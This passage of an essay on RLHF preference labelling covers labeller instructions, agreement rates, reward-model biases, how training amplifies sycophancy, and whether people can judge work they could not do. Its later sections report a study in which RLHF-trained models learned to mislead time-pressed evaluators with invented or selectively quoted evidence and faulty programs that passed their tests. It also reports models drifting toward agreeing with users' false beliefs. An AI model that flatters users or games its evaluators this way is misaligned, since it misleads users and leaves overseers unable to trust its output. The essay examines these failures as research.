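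The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries from the copying model to be accurate, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human-written summaries. They also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text because it was quicker than checking the meaning. The reward model had probably learned the labellers' preferences fairly well, but the labellers were not applying the criteria the researchers intended.

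Stiennon and colleagues, who included several of the same people, responded by supervising labellers much more closely. They paid labellers by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. Each labeller had to write down what the summaries seemed to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read the post might miss.

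Labellers preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, to the Reddit users' own summaries 61 per cent of the time. The figure was 43 per cent for a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries. But the labelling took thousands of hours, as well as much of the researchers' time.

OpenAI then extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might ask for. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked between four and nine outputs for each of another 33,000. A labeller who ranks nine outputs supplies 36 pairwise comparisons but has to read the prompt only once. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter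 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes how Anthropic collected labels, mostly from workers on Mechanical Turk. Workers chatted with a model and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they picked the more helpful and honest reply. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. In the last phase, the researchers retrained the models roughly every week and sent them back to the workers for more labels.

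When Bai and colleagues first assessed their crowdworkers, about 20 of them had produced roughly 80 per cent of the data. The usual quality checks did not suit free conversation. Workers who raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores because the choice between replies was harder, so selecting for agreement would have removed some of the best conversations. The researchers instead chose workers for the quality and variety of their writing.

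| Experiment | Labellers | Preference labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Scale AI freelancers | 5,000 per style task, 60,000 per summary task | Best of four: 38–46% for pairs including a labeller, about 60% between researchers |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Freelancers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | 64,832 | Better of two: 72% between labellers; on one subset, 77% between labellers and researchers and 73% between researchers |
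| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 73% between labellers |
| Bai and colleagues | Mechanical Turk (about 80% of the data) and Upwork | About 118,000 for helpfulness, 44,000 for harmlessness | Better of two: 63% between labellers and researchers |

Chance agreement would be 50 per cent on a choice between two outputs and 25 per cent on a choice among four. Anthropic's 63 per cent was for choices between two, so its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.26. Labels this noisy can still train a useful reward model, because errors partly cancel out over many thousands of examples. On about 320 test comparisons, Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' labels.

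More careful labelling helps too, but it costs money. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. They still usually bought only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Leaving out the labellers who agreed least with others did not improve the reward model.

Even the researchers agreed with each other only about 65 per cent of the time on the hardest pairs. After discussing the comparisons, they agreed about 95 per cent of the time. Some of the increase may be deference to colleagues, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from unsettled questions about the task.

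### Where the specification went

Nobody in these experiments had to define a good answer completely, but the researchers still had to tell labellers what to look for, and they chose the labellers and the prompts. Each of these decisions partly specified what counted as a good answer.

Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues both published instructions for the same task, choosing the best summary of a Reddit post:

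| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a summary good | It is useful, states the important points accurately and makes sense on its own | It captures the essence of the post, reads clearly, is accurate, serves the same purpose, is concise and matches the post's style |
| What makes it bad | It adds information that isn't in the post | It falls short on any of these qualities |
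| How to weigh the qualities | No guidance | Qualities higher on the list generally matter more, but there are no fixed rules |
| Help beyond the text | About 100 comparisons labelled by the researchers | A worked example, paid training, continuing feedback and a chat room |

The later instructions are more detailed, but they don't tell labellers to penalise copying either. Asking for the same style as the post might even encourage it. Stiennon and colleagues nevertheless checked that their models did more than copy. One likely reason the models did so is that their training started from a model already trained on human-written summaries. When Ziegler and colleagues also started from such a model, whole-sentence copying from Reddit posts fell to 6 per cent. The wording of the instructions therefore can't be the only reason for the better results.

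Much of the later specification was never in the document. Stiennon and colleagues told labellers that they would learn through practice and feedback how to balance the different qualities. The researchers said they wanted summaries that were good by their own judgement, and they hired labellers because they couldn't make every comparison themselves. Like Polanyi's teachers, they taught by example a standard that they could only partly describe.

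A single instruction to labellers can have large effects. Ziegler and colleagues told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The labellers did this correctly throughout, but a programming error reversed the sign of the reward overnight, while the researchers slept. The model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

The side effects were milder with InstructGPT. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the result and listed several factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what the model knows. The priorities also changed during the project. Labellers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data,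 but they put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic largely left workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, but gave them examples of answers not to reward, such as an exact flight price that the model could not look up. They also asked workers to check suspicious facts, but workers often preferred replies with broken web links.

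The choice of labellers also matters. OpenAI selected its InstructGPT contractors partly for agreeing with the researchers' rankings and judgements of sensitive text. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22 per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the group clearly did not represent everyone who would use or be affected by the model, and people outside the group might have quite different preferences.

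"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" reports some evidence that the reward model had learned more than the quirks of particular contractors. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6 per cent of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the groups they had learned from. However, all five groups had passed the same screening and worked from the same instructions.

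A reward model also learns mostly about the kinds of requests in its data. InstructGPT's prompts were over 96 per cent English, and most came from OpenAI customers. For much of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which favoured people in their networks. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts in Stiennon and colleagues' dataset were about relationships. Their reward model also worked reasonably well on news articles, but nobody had tested it on medical advice.

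### What else the labels reward

Labellers can follow careful instructions and still reward the wrong qualities. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowd workers to rate outputs from 1 to 5 and another group to mark specific errors in the same outputs. They then estimated how much each type of error lowered the rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, while factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered it much less.

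The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models sound either authoritative or unsure. They checked a sample of the outputs for errors themselves and compared their findings with the crowd's. Workers missed factual errors, and missed more when the output was assertive. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, but this alone doesn't show that sounding confident raises quality ratings, since better answers may simply sound more confident. The missed errors are harder to explain that way, and they suggest that telling labellers to mark down false statements would only partly help.

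Length has a similar effect. The models trained by Stiennon and colleagues wrote longer summaries than people did. Adjusting for length lowered their win rate against human-written summaries by about 5 percentage points, though the largest model still won about 65 per cent of comparisons. A longer summary can include more of the post, so some of the preference for length was reasonable.

The reward model exaggerated this preference for longer summaries. Labellers made small edits to improve some summaries, and other people then chose between the original and edited versions. When an edit shortened the summary, people picked the improved version 76.4 per cent of the time, but the reward model picked it only 62.6 per cent of the time.

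Reward models can exaggerate other patterns too. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a collection used to train many leading open-source reward models. When only one of the two answers used a list or similar structure, people had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one contained jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, a very slight preference.

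The researchers then rewrote answers to exaggerate their length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, while trying to keep everything else the same. Reward models trained on that collection disagreed with the majority of three human judges in more than half of the cases involving jargon or vagueness. On average, the exaggerated features had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The rewritten answers are more extreme than ordinary ones, but a model trained to get high scores may also produce such extreme answers.

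### Agreeing with the reader

Preference labels are one cause of sycophancy in language models. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises an analysis of existing human preference data, which found that labellers were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's views.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how training can magnify such a preference. In theory, under the best trained model with the penalty described earlier, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Answers with higher scores become more common, and a smaller penalty strengthens the effect.

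Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original model agrees in 20 per cent of its answers. Other things being equal, labellers prefer the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, to the score of an agreeable answer. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(log(1.5)/0.1), or about 58. The odds rise from 1:4 to 58:4, so a fairly mild preference among labellers leads the trained model to agree about 94 per cent of the time.

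Real training usually stops short of this theoretical optimum, and labellers who notice the false belief may prefer an answer that corrects it. If accurate answers score higher on average, light training makes the model less sycophantic, but heavy training can still make it more sycophantic if a few agreeable answers have extremely high scores. Shapira and colleagues found in experiments that reward models often favoured agreement, and that the size and direction of this bias predicted which way the model's behaviour would change.

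*One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models and found sycophancy in all of them, though much less in the four newer models than in the older one.

### Attempts to correct the labels

The most direct remedy is to add training examples that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues created pairs of answers, marked the flattering, vague or wordy one as worse, and also trained reward models on these pairs. The models' disagreement with human judges fell from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, while their performance on a general test of reward models stayed about the same.

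Another approach is to subtract points for the unwanted feature. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers fitted a reward model to preferences written by another AI, which followed a document that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The reward model still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Because it scored answers on a list of named qualities, the researchers could see this weight and turn it into a penalty. All three models they trained with the penalty became less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on types of text left out of training. Shapira and colleagues calculated the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic.

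A penalty that corrects one problem can also create another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for length. Its answers became shorter but more confident, and it got more trivia questions wrong, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible.

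The penalties were severe, however. The milder one took away 4 points for every 100 tokens (words or word fragments). If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula, a 4-point gap turns an even choice into a 98 per cent preference. A gentler penalty might have caused less damage.

Lamparth and colleagues are more convincing in their wider criticism that researchers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, even though training produces new answers that may exploit a different weakness. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a correction had removed a bias rather than shifted it elsewhere. They recommend training or selecting outputs with the corrected reward model, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

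### Preference labels in 2026

Preference labels are still useful in 2026 mainly for qualities that a program can't check. Lamparth and colleagues describe RLHF and related methods as using human judgements to shape behaviour on "non-verifiable objectives". Yin and colleagues improved open-ended conversation with a reward model, which shows why developers would want preference labels.

Direct preference optimisation trains the main model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, and language models now provide some of the preferences. Both approaches still depend on somebody deciding what counts as the better answer, and a labeller can only choose well if the task isn't too hard for them to judge.

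With verifiable rewards, a program that gives points for a false answer has a mistake in its test, which its author can correct. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reward model, by contrast, may be predicting the labellers' preferences accurately when it gives points for agreeing with a false belief. A developer who wants to correct it has to decide what the labellers should have preferred, and so has to write part of the specification.

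## When labellers disagree, who is wrong?

Labellers often disagree about which of two outputs is better, and a developer has to decide what to do about the minority. Suppose five labellers compare two answers to "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?", a question examined in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024). One answer is 356 words long and lists factors to consider. The other says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Three labellers pick the short answer and two pick the long one.

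A majority vote records a win for the short answer, as if the other two labellers had made a mistake. They may have, but the same votes could come about in several ways:

| Cause of the split | Who is wrong? | What the requester should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness: the two clicked without reading | The two | Discard their votes and ask two other people |
| Ambiguous instructions: the form asks for the "more helpful" answer, which the two took to mean the more complete one | The requester | Add a line about length and have all five label the pair again |
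| Taste: all five understood the task, and the two like to see their options set out | Nobody | Record both preferences |
| Expertise: the short answer includes a false claim about silver, which only the two noticed | The three | Check the claim and overrule the majority |

Taste and expertise both produce real differences between people, but only a dispute about facts has a right answer that the majority can miss.

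Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed 10 researchers and arrived at a similar list of causes. Their list also includes examples that don't contain enough information to label, like the ImageNet photographs that couldn't show whether a horse was two years old. They also warn that managers often treat all disagreement as error. In one study they cite, managers rejected the work of many labellers and refused to pay them, even though the tasks were probably at fault. Hiring new labellers would not have helped, because they would have faced the same tasks.

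### Finding the cause

The split alone is weak evidence of why the labellers disagreed. If five people each chose by flipping a coin, they would split 3–2 in 20 of the 32 possible outcomes, or 62.5 per cent of the time. More labels would show how popular the short answer is, but not why people chose it.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves this for the usual setup, in which anonymous labellers must pick one of two answers. An even split could come from people who each choose at random, two camps with firm and opposite views, or people with no preference who pick one because the form requires it.

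Asking the same labellers again can distinguish firm views from random choice. Suppose 60 per cent of votes go to the short answer. Two different labellers will then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time. If everyone chooses at random, with a 60 per cent chance of picking the short answer, one labeller asked twice will also give different answers 48 per cent of the time. If 60 per cent of people firmly prefer the short answer and the rest firmly prefer the long one, nobody's answer will change. In general,

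disagreement between labellers − labellers' disagreement with themselves = τ / 2

where τ is the variance between people's average votes, counting a vote for one answer as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. Adding a "no clear preference" button reveals the people who were choosing only because they had to.

A lasting disagreement can come from unclear instructions or differences in expertise as well as from taste. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "complete" will probably read it the same way next week, and an expert will notice the same false claim. To find out whether the instructions are at fault, the requester has to ask labellers for their reasons, or clarify the instructions and see whether the disagreement disappears.

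These checks can take a lot of labels. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated labellers, using 512 ordinary labels per question, plus up to 64 repeated pairs and 64 answers that allowed abstention. Few teams try even a small version. Harvey and colleagues cite a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report measuring whether labellers agree with themselves, and one researcher they interviewed doubted that anyone had ever done it.

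Careless labellers don't form an obvious group either. Ghafouri and colleagues found that self-consistency varied smoothly from person to person in both of their datasets, so any cut-off for removing people is somewhat arbitrary. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked labellers' reading through their mouse movements and found no link between reading less of an answer and disagreeing more.

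### Careful experts disagree too

Trained people can disagree substantially even when they grade work in their own field, which suggests that disagreement doesn't come mainly from carelessness or ignorance. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and machines grade written legal answers, describes several studies that found such disagreement. In one, 15 or 16 correctors graded each of 15 scripts from a German mock exam for beginners, on a scale of 0 to 18 points. They had a model solution, but no scheme for awarding the points. The highest and lowest marks for the same script differed by 6.47 points on average, over a third of the scale.

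Comparing the highest and lowest of 15 marks makes the graders look further apart than they usually are. If the marks roughly follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen graders would differ by about 2 points, which could still easily change a student's grade.

In another German study, three blind reviewers graded 45 answers to legal cases, and their single-rater reliability was 0.63. This means that differences between the answers account for about 63 per cent of the variation in individual marks. The rest comes from the reviewers. Averaging several graders helps, and a standard formula predicts by how much:

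reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of graders and r is the reliability of one. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study, one professor's reliability was 0.58. The formula gives 0.96 for the average of all 17, which matches the study's figure. But a reliability of 0.96 means only that another 17 similar professors would produce nearly the same averages, not that the averages are right.

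Some of the disagreement comes from missing instructions. In a comparison of two groups of graders, a point scheme reduced the spread of marks from 5.25 to 2.94 points. But much disagreement remains even with detailed criteria. Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Exposía*, had two instructors grade each of 55 students' computer science research proposals on 36 criteria. The instructors had written guidelines and training, and spent one to two hours on each proposal, including written feedback. On a measure that gives partial credit for near misses, their agreement was 0.97 for form and structure and 0.93 for the schedule. It was lowest on content, at 0.77 for the approach, 0.76 for the motivation and 0.62 for the methodology. These figures overstate agreement, because on some criteria nearly every proposal got the same mark. After correction for chance, agreement averaged only 0.20.

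One student's draft proposal described broad aims without stating a research question. Both instructors noticed this, but they disagreed about how much it mattered. One gave the draft 1 point out of 2 for that criterion, and the other gave it 0.

Business graders disagreed even about what to look for. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) asked three people with experience of business-school grading to write their own checklists for AI answers to business cases, and then to score the answers. They all had the same case and expert solution. On the ten answers that all three scored, the checklists averaged 10.7 items, and pairs of checklists differed in length by an average of 3.6 items. Only 46.7 per cent of the pairs of scores were within ten percentage points of each other, and the scores for one answer ranged from 0 to 100 per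 cent. Ten answers are too few for a precise estimate, but each of these graders would clearly have given a model a different training signal.

Experts may agree more about which of two answers is better than about how good each one is. In a study that Nagl reviews, attorneys judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their pairwise comparisons had a correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while their rubric scores had a correlation of only 0.15. However, the researchers had used prompts to create the quality levels, so the better answers were better in every respect. Real answers are often better in one way and worse in another, like the two about the necklace.

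### Why preferences split

Zhang and colleagues studied why labellers disagreed in two large datasets of comparisons between chatbot answers. MultiPref contains 10,000 pairs with four labellers each, and HelpSteer2 contains 12,000 pairs with three to five. The original releases contained only combined labels, which hid the disagreements, so Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels. They counted a pair as split if labellers preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Labellers split on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2.

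The researchers then read samples of the split pairs and classified the likely causes. A pair could have more than one.

| Some of the causes | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | The two answers about the necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A comparison of two cities' hot pots, organised by feature or by city | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one chatbot described itself and the other started acting as one | 20% | 22% |
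| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | A doubtful claim about an algorithm | 14% | 24% |
| Style of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a prejudiced question | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influenced more than 75 per cent of the disagreements. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual preferences rather than labellers' mistakes.

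The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentage suggests. The "errors" in the table are the chatbots' errors, and the list of causes has no category for careless labelling. If a labeller had clicked at random on the necklace question, the researchers would probably have attributed the split to length. They also had to infer the causes from the answers. When three of them classified the same pairs independently, their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.6, so they disagreed a fair amount about the causes. Still, about a fifth of the split pairs involved an unclear request, which more careful labellers could not have fixed.

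### Settling on one answer

Developers usually treat disagreement as noise and let a majority or a senior reviewer settle it. This is clearly right for factual questions, such as whether silver tarnishes, because one side is wrong. Discussion can also resolve many disagreements, as it did when Stiennon and colleagues talked over their hardest summary comparisons. And many systems need a single answer. Three of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees believed some of their examples were genuinely ambiguous but still needed one label for each.

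A majority vote settles disagreements using only the labels already collected. Expert adjudication takes much more time, because a second opinion on a research proposal can take as long as the first.

A single final label doesn't show how close the vote was, so a model trained on it will treat a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly on split pairs as on pairs where labellers agreed. Training on every individual vote, instead of the majority's choice, did not fix this.

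A team that needs high agreement may also redesign the task in ways that lose information. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. The team got more consistent labels by using longer passages, but this meant that a remark repeated three times counted only once. The interviewee pointed out that repetition matters because people are more affected by a claim when they hear it five times.

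### Keeping every vote

Other researchers want models to learn the whole distribution of labels. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this work, distinguishes random variation between labellers from systematic variation, which a model may be able to learn. If people with technical training tend to prefer detailed answers, for example, averaging their votes with everyone else's loses useful information about that preference.

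The main drawback of labelling each comparison several times is that the same number of labels covers fewer comparisons. A budget of 60,000 labels covers 60,000 comparisons once each, or 12,000 five times each. Stiennon and colleagues usually chose to cover more comparisons.

Zhang and colleagues built a reward model that predicts both an average score for each answer and how much people's scores will vary. On MultiPref, it predicted labellers' choices as accurately as a standard reward model (66.4 per cent against 66.3) and was better at detecting disagreement. Given one pair of answers that sharply split labellers and another on which they agreed, it identified the split pair 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for the standard model and 50 per cent for guessing. A developer could use these predictions to remove contested pairs from training or handle them separately,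 although the model would still miss many of them.

A finished model can lose the minority's view even if the dataset keeps every vote. Suppose a reward model learns exactly that 60 per cent of people prefer a short answer to a long one. Training can magnify this preference, as it did the mild preference for agreement in the sycophancy example. On the same assumptions, a model that began by giving each answer half the time would end up giving the short one 98 per cent of the time. The 40 per cent who prefer the long answer would almost never see it.

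The distribution also includes careless votes. If two of five labellers disagree with the rest, a developer who keeps all five votes without knowing why they differ may be preserving a difference in taste or a failure to read the answers.

### Choosing a group or writing a policy

If people want different things, a developer can decide openly whose preferences count, but it needs to know who the labellers are. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Participants completed a survey about their background and values, chose their own topics, and used a slider to rate up to four models' answers to their opening message. The researchers deliberately did not tell them what a good answer was.

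Participants mostly agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided about the importance of a model being aligned with their values, which they rated 54 on average.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, one model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. Some of this is chance, since rankings based on any 100 participants varied a lot, and people in different places may have talked about different things. But even the most popular model in the American sample had only a 45 per cent chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared alongside three others.

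Kirk and colleagues also simulated small groups choosing one model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, the result tended to suit Americans as a whole less well than when a representative sample of 100 Americans chose. When 100 white Americans chose, non-white participants were worse off, even though the result suited the population slightly better on average.

Collecting this kind of data is not especially expensive. At £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes each, the participants' pay comes to about £16,000, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time. Recruiting a representative group is harder. All the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

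*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a later dataset, Community Alignment, in which two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people labelled each of 2,582 prompts, which lets researchers compare different people's reactions to the same request. The paper found that language models' usual answers to a prompt were too similar to reveal what people disagreed about, so the dataset uses sets of answers generated to differ from one another.

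Choosing a group narrows the disagreement, but the group's members will still disagree. A written policy can settle those cases in advance. The policy might be that a model should ask what the user means when a request is unclear, or refuse a request if any users think it should. German examination law has a policy of this kind, which forbids examiners from marking a solution wrong if it is defensible and the student has argued for it consistently and with weighty reasons, even if it departs from the model solution.

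An explicit policy can make labels more consistent. In a study that Nagl also reviews, three examiners graded 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.36 overall but 0.75 where the grading regulation was explicit. But examiners can apply a bad regulation as consistently as a good one. Somebody has to write the policy and defend it to the people whose preferences it overrides.

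A model that follows such a policy may also do worse on common tests, which increasingly use another language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that one such judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of MultiPref's split pairs, almost the same rate as when labellers agreed. They then looked at some of the most divisive examples in WildBench, a test based on real users' requests. In six of the examples with unclear requests, a model had asked the user to clarify, and the judge marked it down in five.

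## Can labellers judge work they could not do themselves?

Nearly all the labellers who disagreed about necklaces, recipes and student proposals could have done the work they were judging. Developers also want labels for work their labellers could not do, such as writing difficult programs or reports on specialised subjects.

The usual argument that labellers can judge work they could not do themselves is that judging is easier than doing. Someone who can't cook can still tell that a steak is burnt. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, write that RLHF takes advantage of this, because people can usually evaluate an AI's output faster and more easily than they can produce an ideal one. They also expected that models would soon improve so much that even experienced experts could not reliably assess their work.

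### When checking is easier

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, draw an analogy with the theory of computation, in which some problems have solutions that are easy to check but seem hard to find. In one of their test tasks, a logic puzzle, the model had to set each of several letters to true or false to satisfy a list of rules such as "a is true or b is false". With 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ possible combinations, and no known method can quickly solve every large puzzle of this kind. But anyone can check a proposed combination by going through the rules once, and can show that it is wrong by pointing to a single broken rule.

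This advantage disappears if the proposed answer is that no setting works. The labeller has no broken rule to point to, and nobody knows how to write a short proof for every such puzzle. Reports and advice often contain similar claims, such as "no trial has found serious side effects" or "these are the main risks". One overlooked trial that found serious side effects would refute the first claim, but a labeller can confirm it only by repeating the search.

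| Work | Fairly easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked proof | Whether each step follows (a program does this) | Whether the formal statement means what the reader wanted |
| Program | Whether it passes the tests | How it behaves on inputs nobody tried |
| Long report | Whether a figure matches its source | Whether the report leaves out something important |
| Advice on eye surgery | Whether it mentions the usual risks | Whether this patient would be better off |
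| Research plan | Whether the budget adds up | Whether the idea will work |

The easy checks cover most of what matters in proofs and programs, but a labeller may need as much knowledge to judge the other three kinds of work as to do them.

### Two tests of crowd workers

Even when labellers have the knowledge, they may not use it. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) asked 780 Mechanical Turk workers whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a language model. Each worker read five passages of a little over 100 words. Workers who saw texts by GPT-2 were right 57.9 per cent of the time. Those who saw texts by its successor, GPT-3, were right 49.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

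In a sample of the workers' explanations, 47 per cent of the points concerned form, such as spelling and tone, and 25 per cent concerned content. GPT-3 already wrote fluently, so form did little to help workers tell its text from human writing. Some workers disagreed about whether spelling mistakes were a sign of a human or a machine author.

The researchers then gave new groups of workers brief training. Accuracy was 52 per cent with written instructions, 53 per cent with pairs of human and machine texts to compare, and 55 per cent with three practice examples and explanations. Only the practice examples made a statistically significant difference. They also doubled the share of workers' comments that were about content, so they changed what workers looked at more than they improved accuracy.

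Workers who fail to recognise a machine's writing may still be good judges of quality, since the machine's text may be just as good as a person's. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021) tested judgements of quality more directly in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers and three English teachers to rate stories of up to 150 words from 1 to 5. Reddit users had written 200 of the stories, and GPT-2 had written others for the same prompts.

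| Raters | Coherence: human and GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt: human and GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who saw one kind of story | 3.92–4.11 and 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 and 3.44 |
| Workers who saw both side by side | 3.83 and 3.39 | 3.49 and 2.70 |
| Teachers, who rated each kind separately | 4.38 and 3.73 | 3.82 and 2.54 |

The ranges come from three groups of workers who rated the human stories on different days. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, which the teachers noticed but most workers apparently didn't. About 42 per cent of the workers' ratings came from people who typically spent under 40 seconds reading a story and giving all four ratings. The teachers averaged 70 seconds on a human story and 87 on a GPT-2 story. The GPT-2 stories took longer partly because the teachers were trying to work out the intended meaning.

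Seeing both stories together helped the workers a lot, which favours preference labels over scores. The teachers cost only slightly more, at $187.50 for three ratings of 200 stories, compared with $144 for the workers. The teachers often disagreed about coherence, but when two of them discussed some of their worst disagreements, they resolved about 80 per cent.

### Training a model to please a hurried judge

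A model trained on people's judgements may learn to exploit whatever those people fail to check. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* by asking people to judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it on their own test cases. The researchers knew the right answers and paid evaluators more for correct decisions. They recruited 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers, and 10 students with Python experience to judge the programs.

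The researchers trained the question-answering model with two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and the other on people's judgements of arguments about such passages. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
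|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% and 48.2% | 46.7% and 70.2% |
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% and 58.5% | 41.0% and 65.1% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% and 45.7% | 29.6% and 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. With the specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed at random. They put in at least as much effort after the models were trained, using the full three minutes in both cases and spending slightly longer on the programs. The models' arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented or selectively quoted evidence was more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed more of the evaluators' own tests.

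However, the training had serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward models were not given the passages. So the model usually couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward models couldn't assess whether its answers were correct. The code also cut short about a third of the programming problems.

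Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward, using a newer model and giving the full passage to both models. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. They did not repeat the human evaluations or rerun the other two settings.

The evaluators had seen the passages and the outputs fooled them, so the results are still good evidence that a model trained to sound right can mislead people in a hurry. They are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such a model, because most developers would let the model read the passage.

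For open-ended tasks, though, the missing information may be impossible to supply, such as a patient's view of eye surgery ten years later. Missing information doesn't always lead to misleading answers. When Chandna and colleagues shortened the passages again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose.

### Asking a model to find the faults

If people miss mistakes because they lack time or knowledge, a model could point the mistakes out. Saunders and colleagues tried this with summaries that answered a question about a passage:

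1. A labeller receives the passage, the question and the summary.
2. A model writes eight criticisms of the summary.
3. The labeller accepts, edits or ignores each one, and adds any others.
4. The labeller rates the summary.

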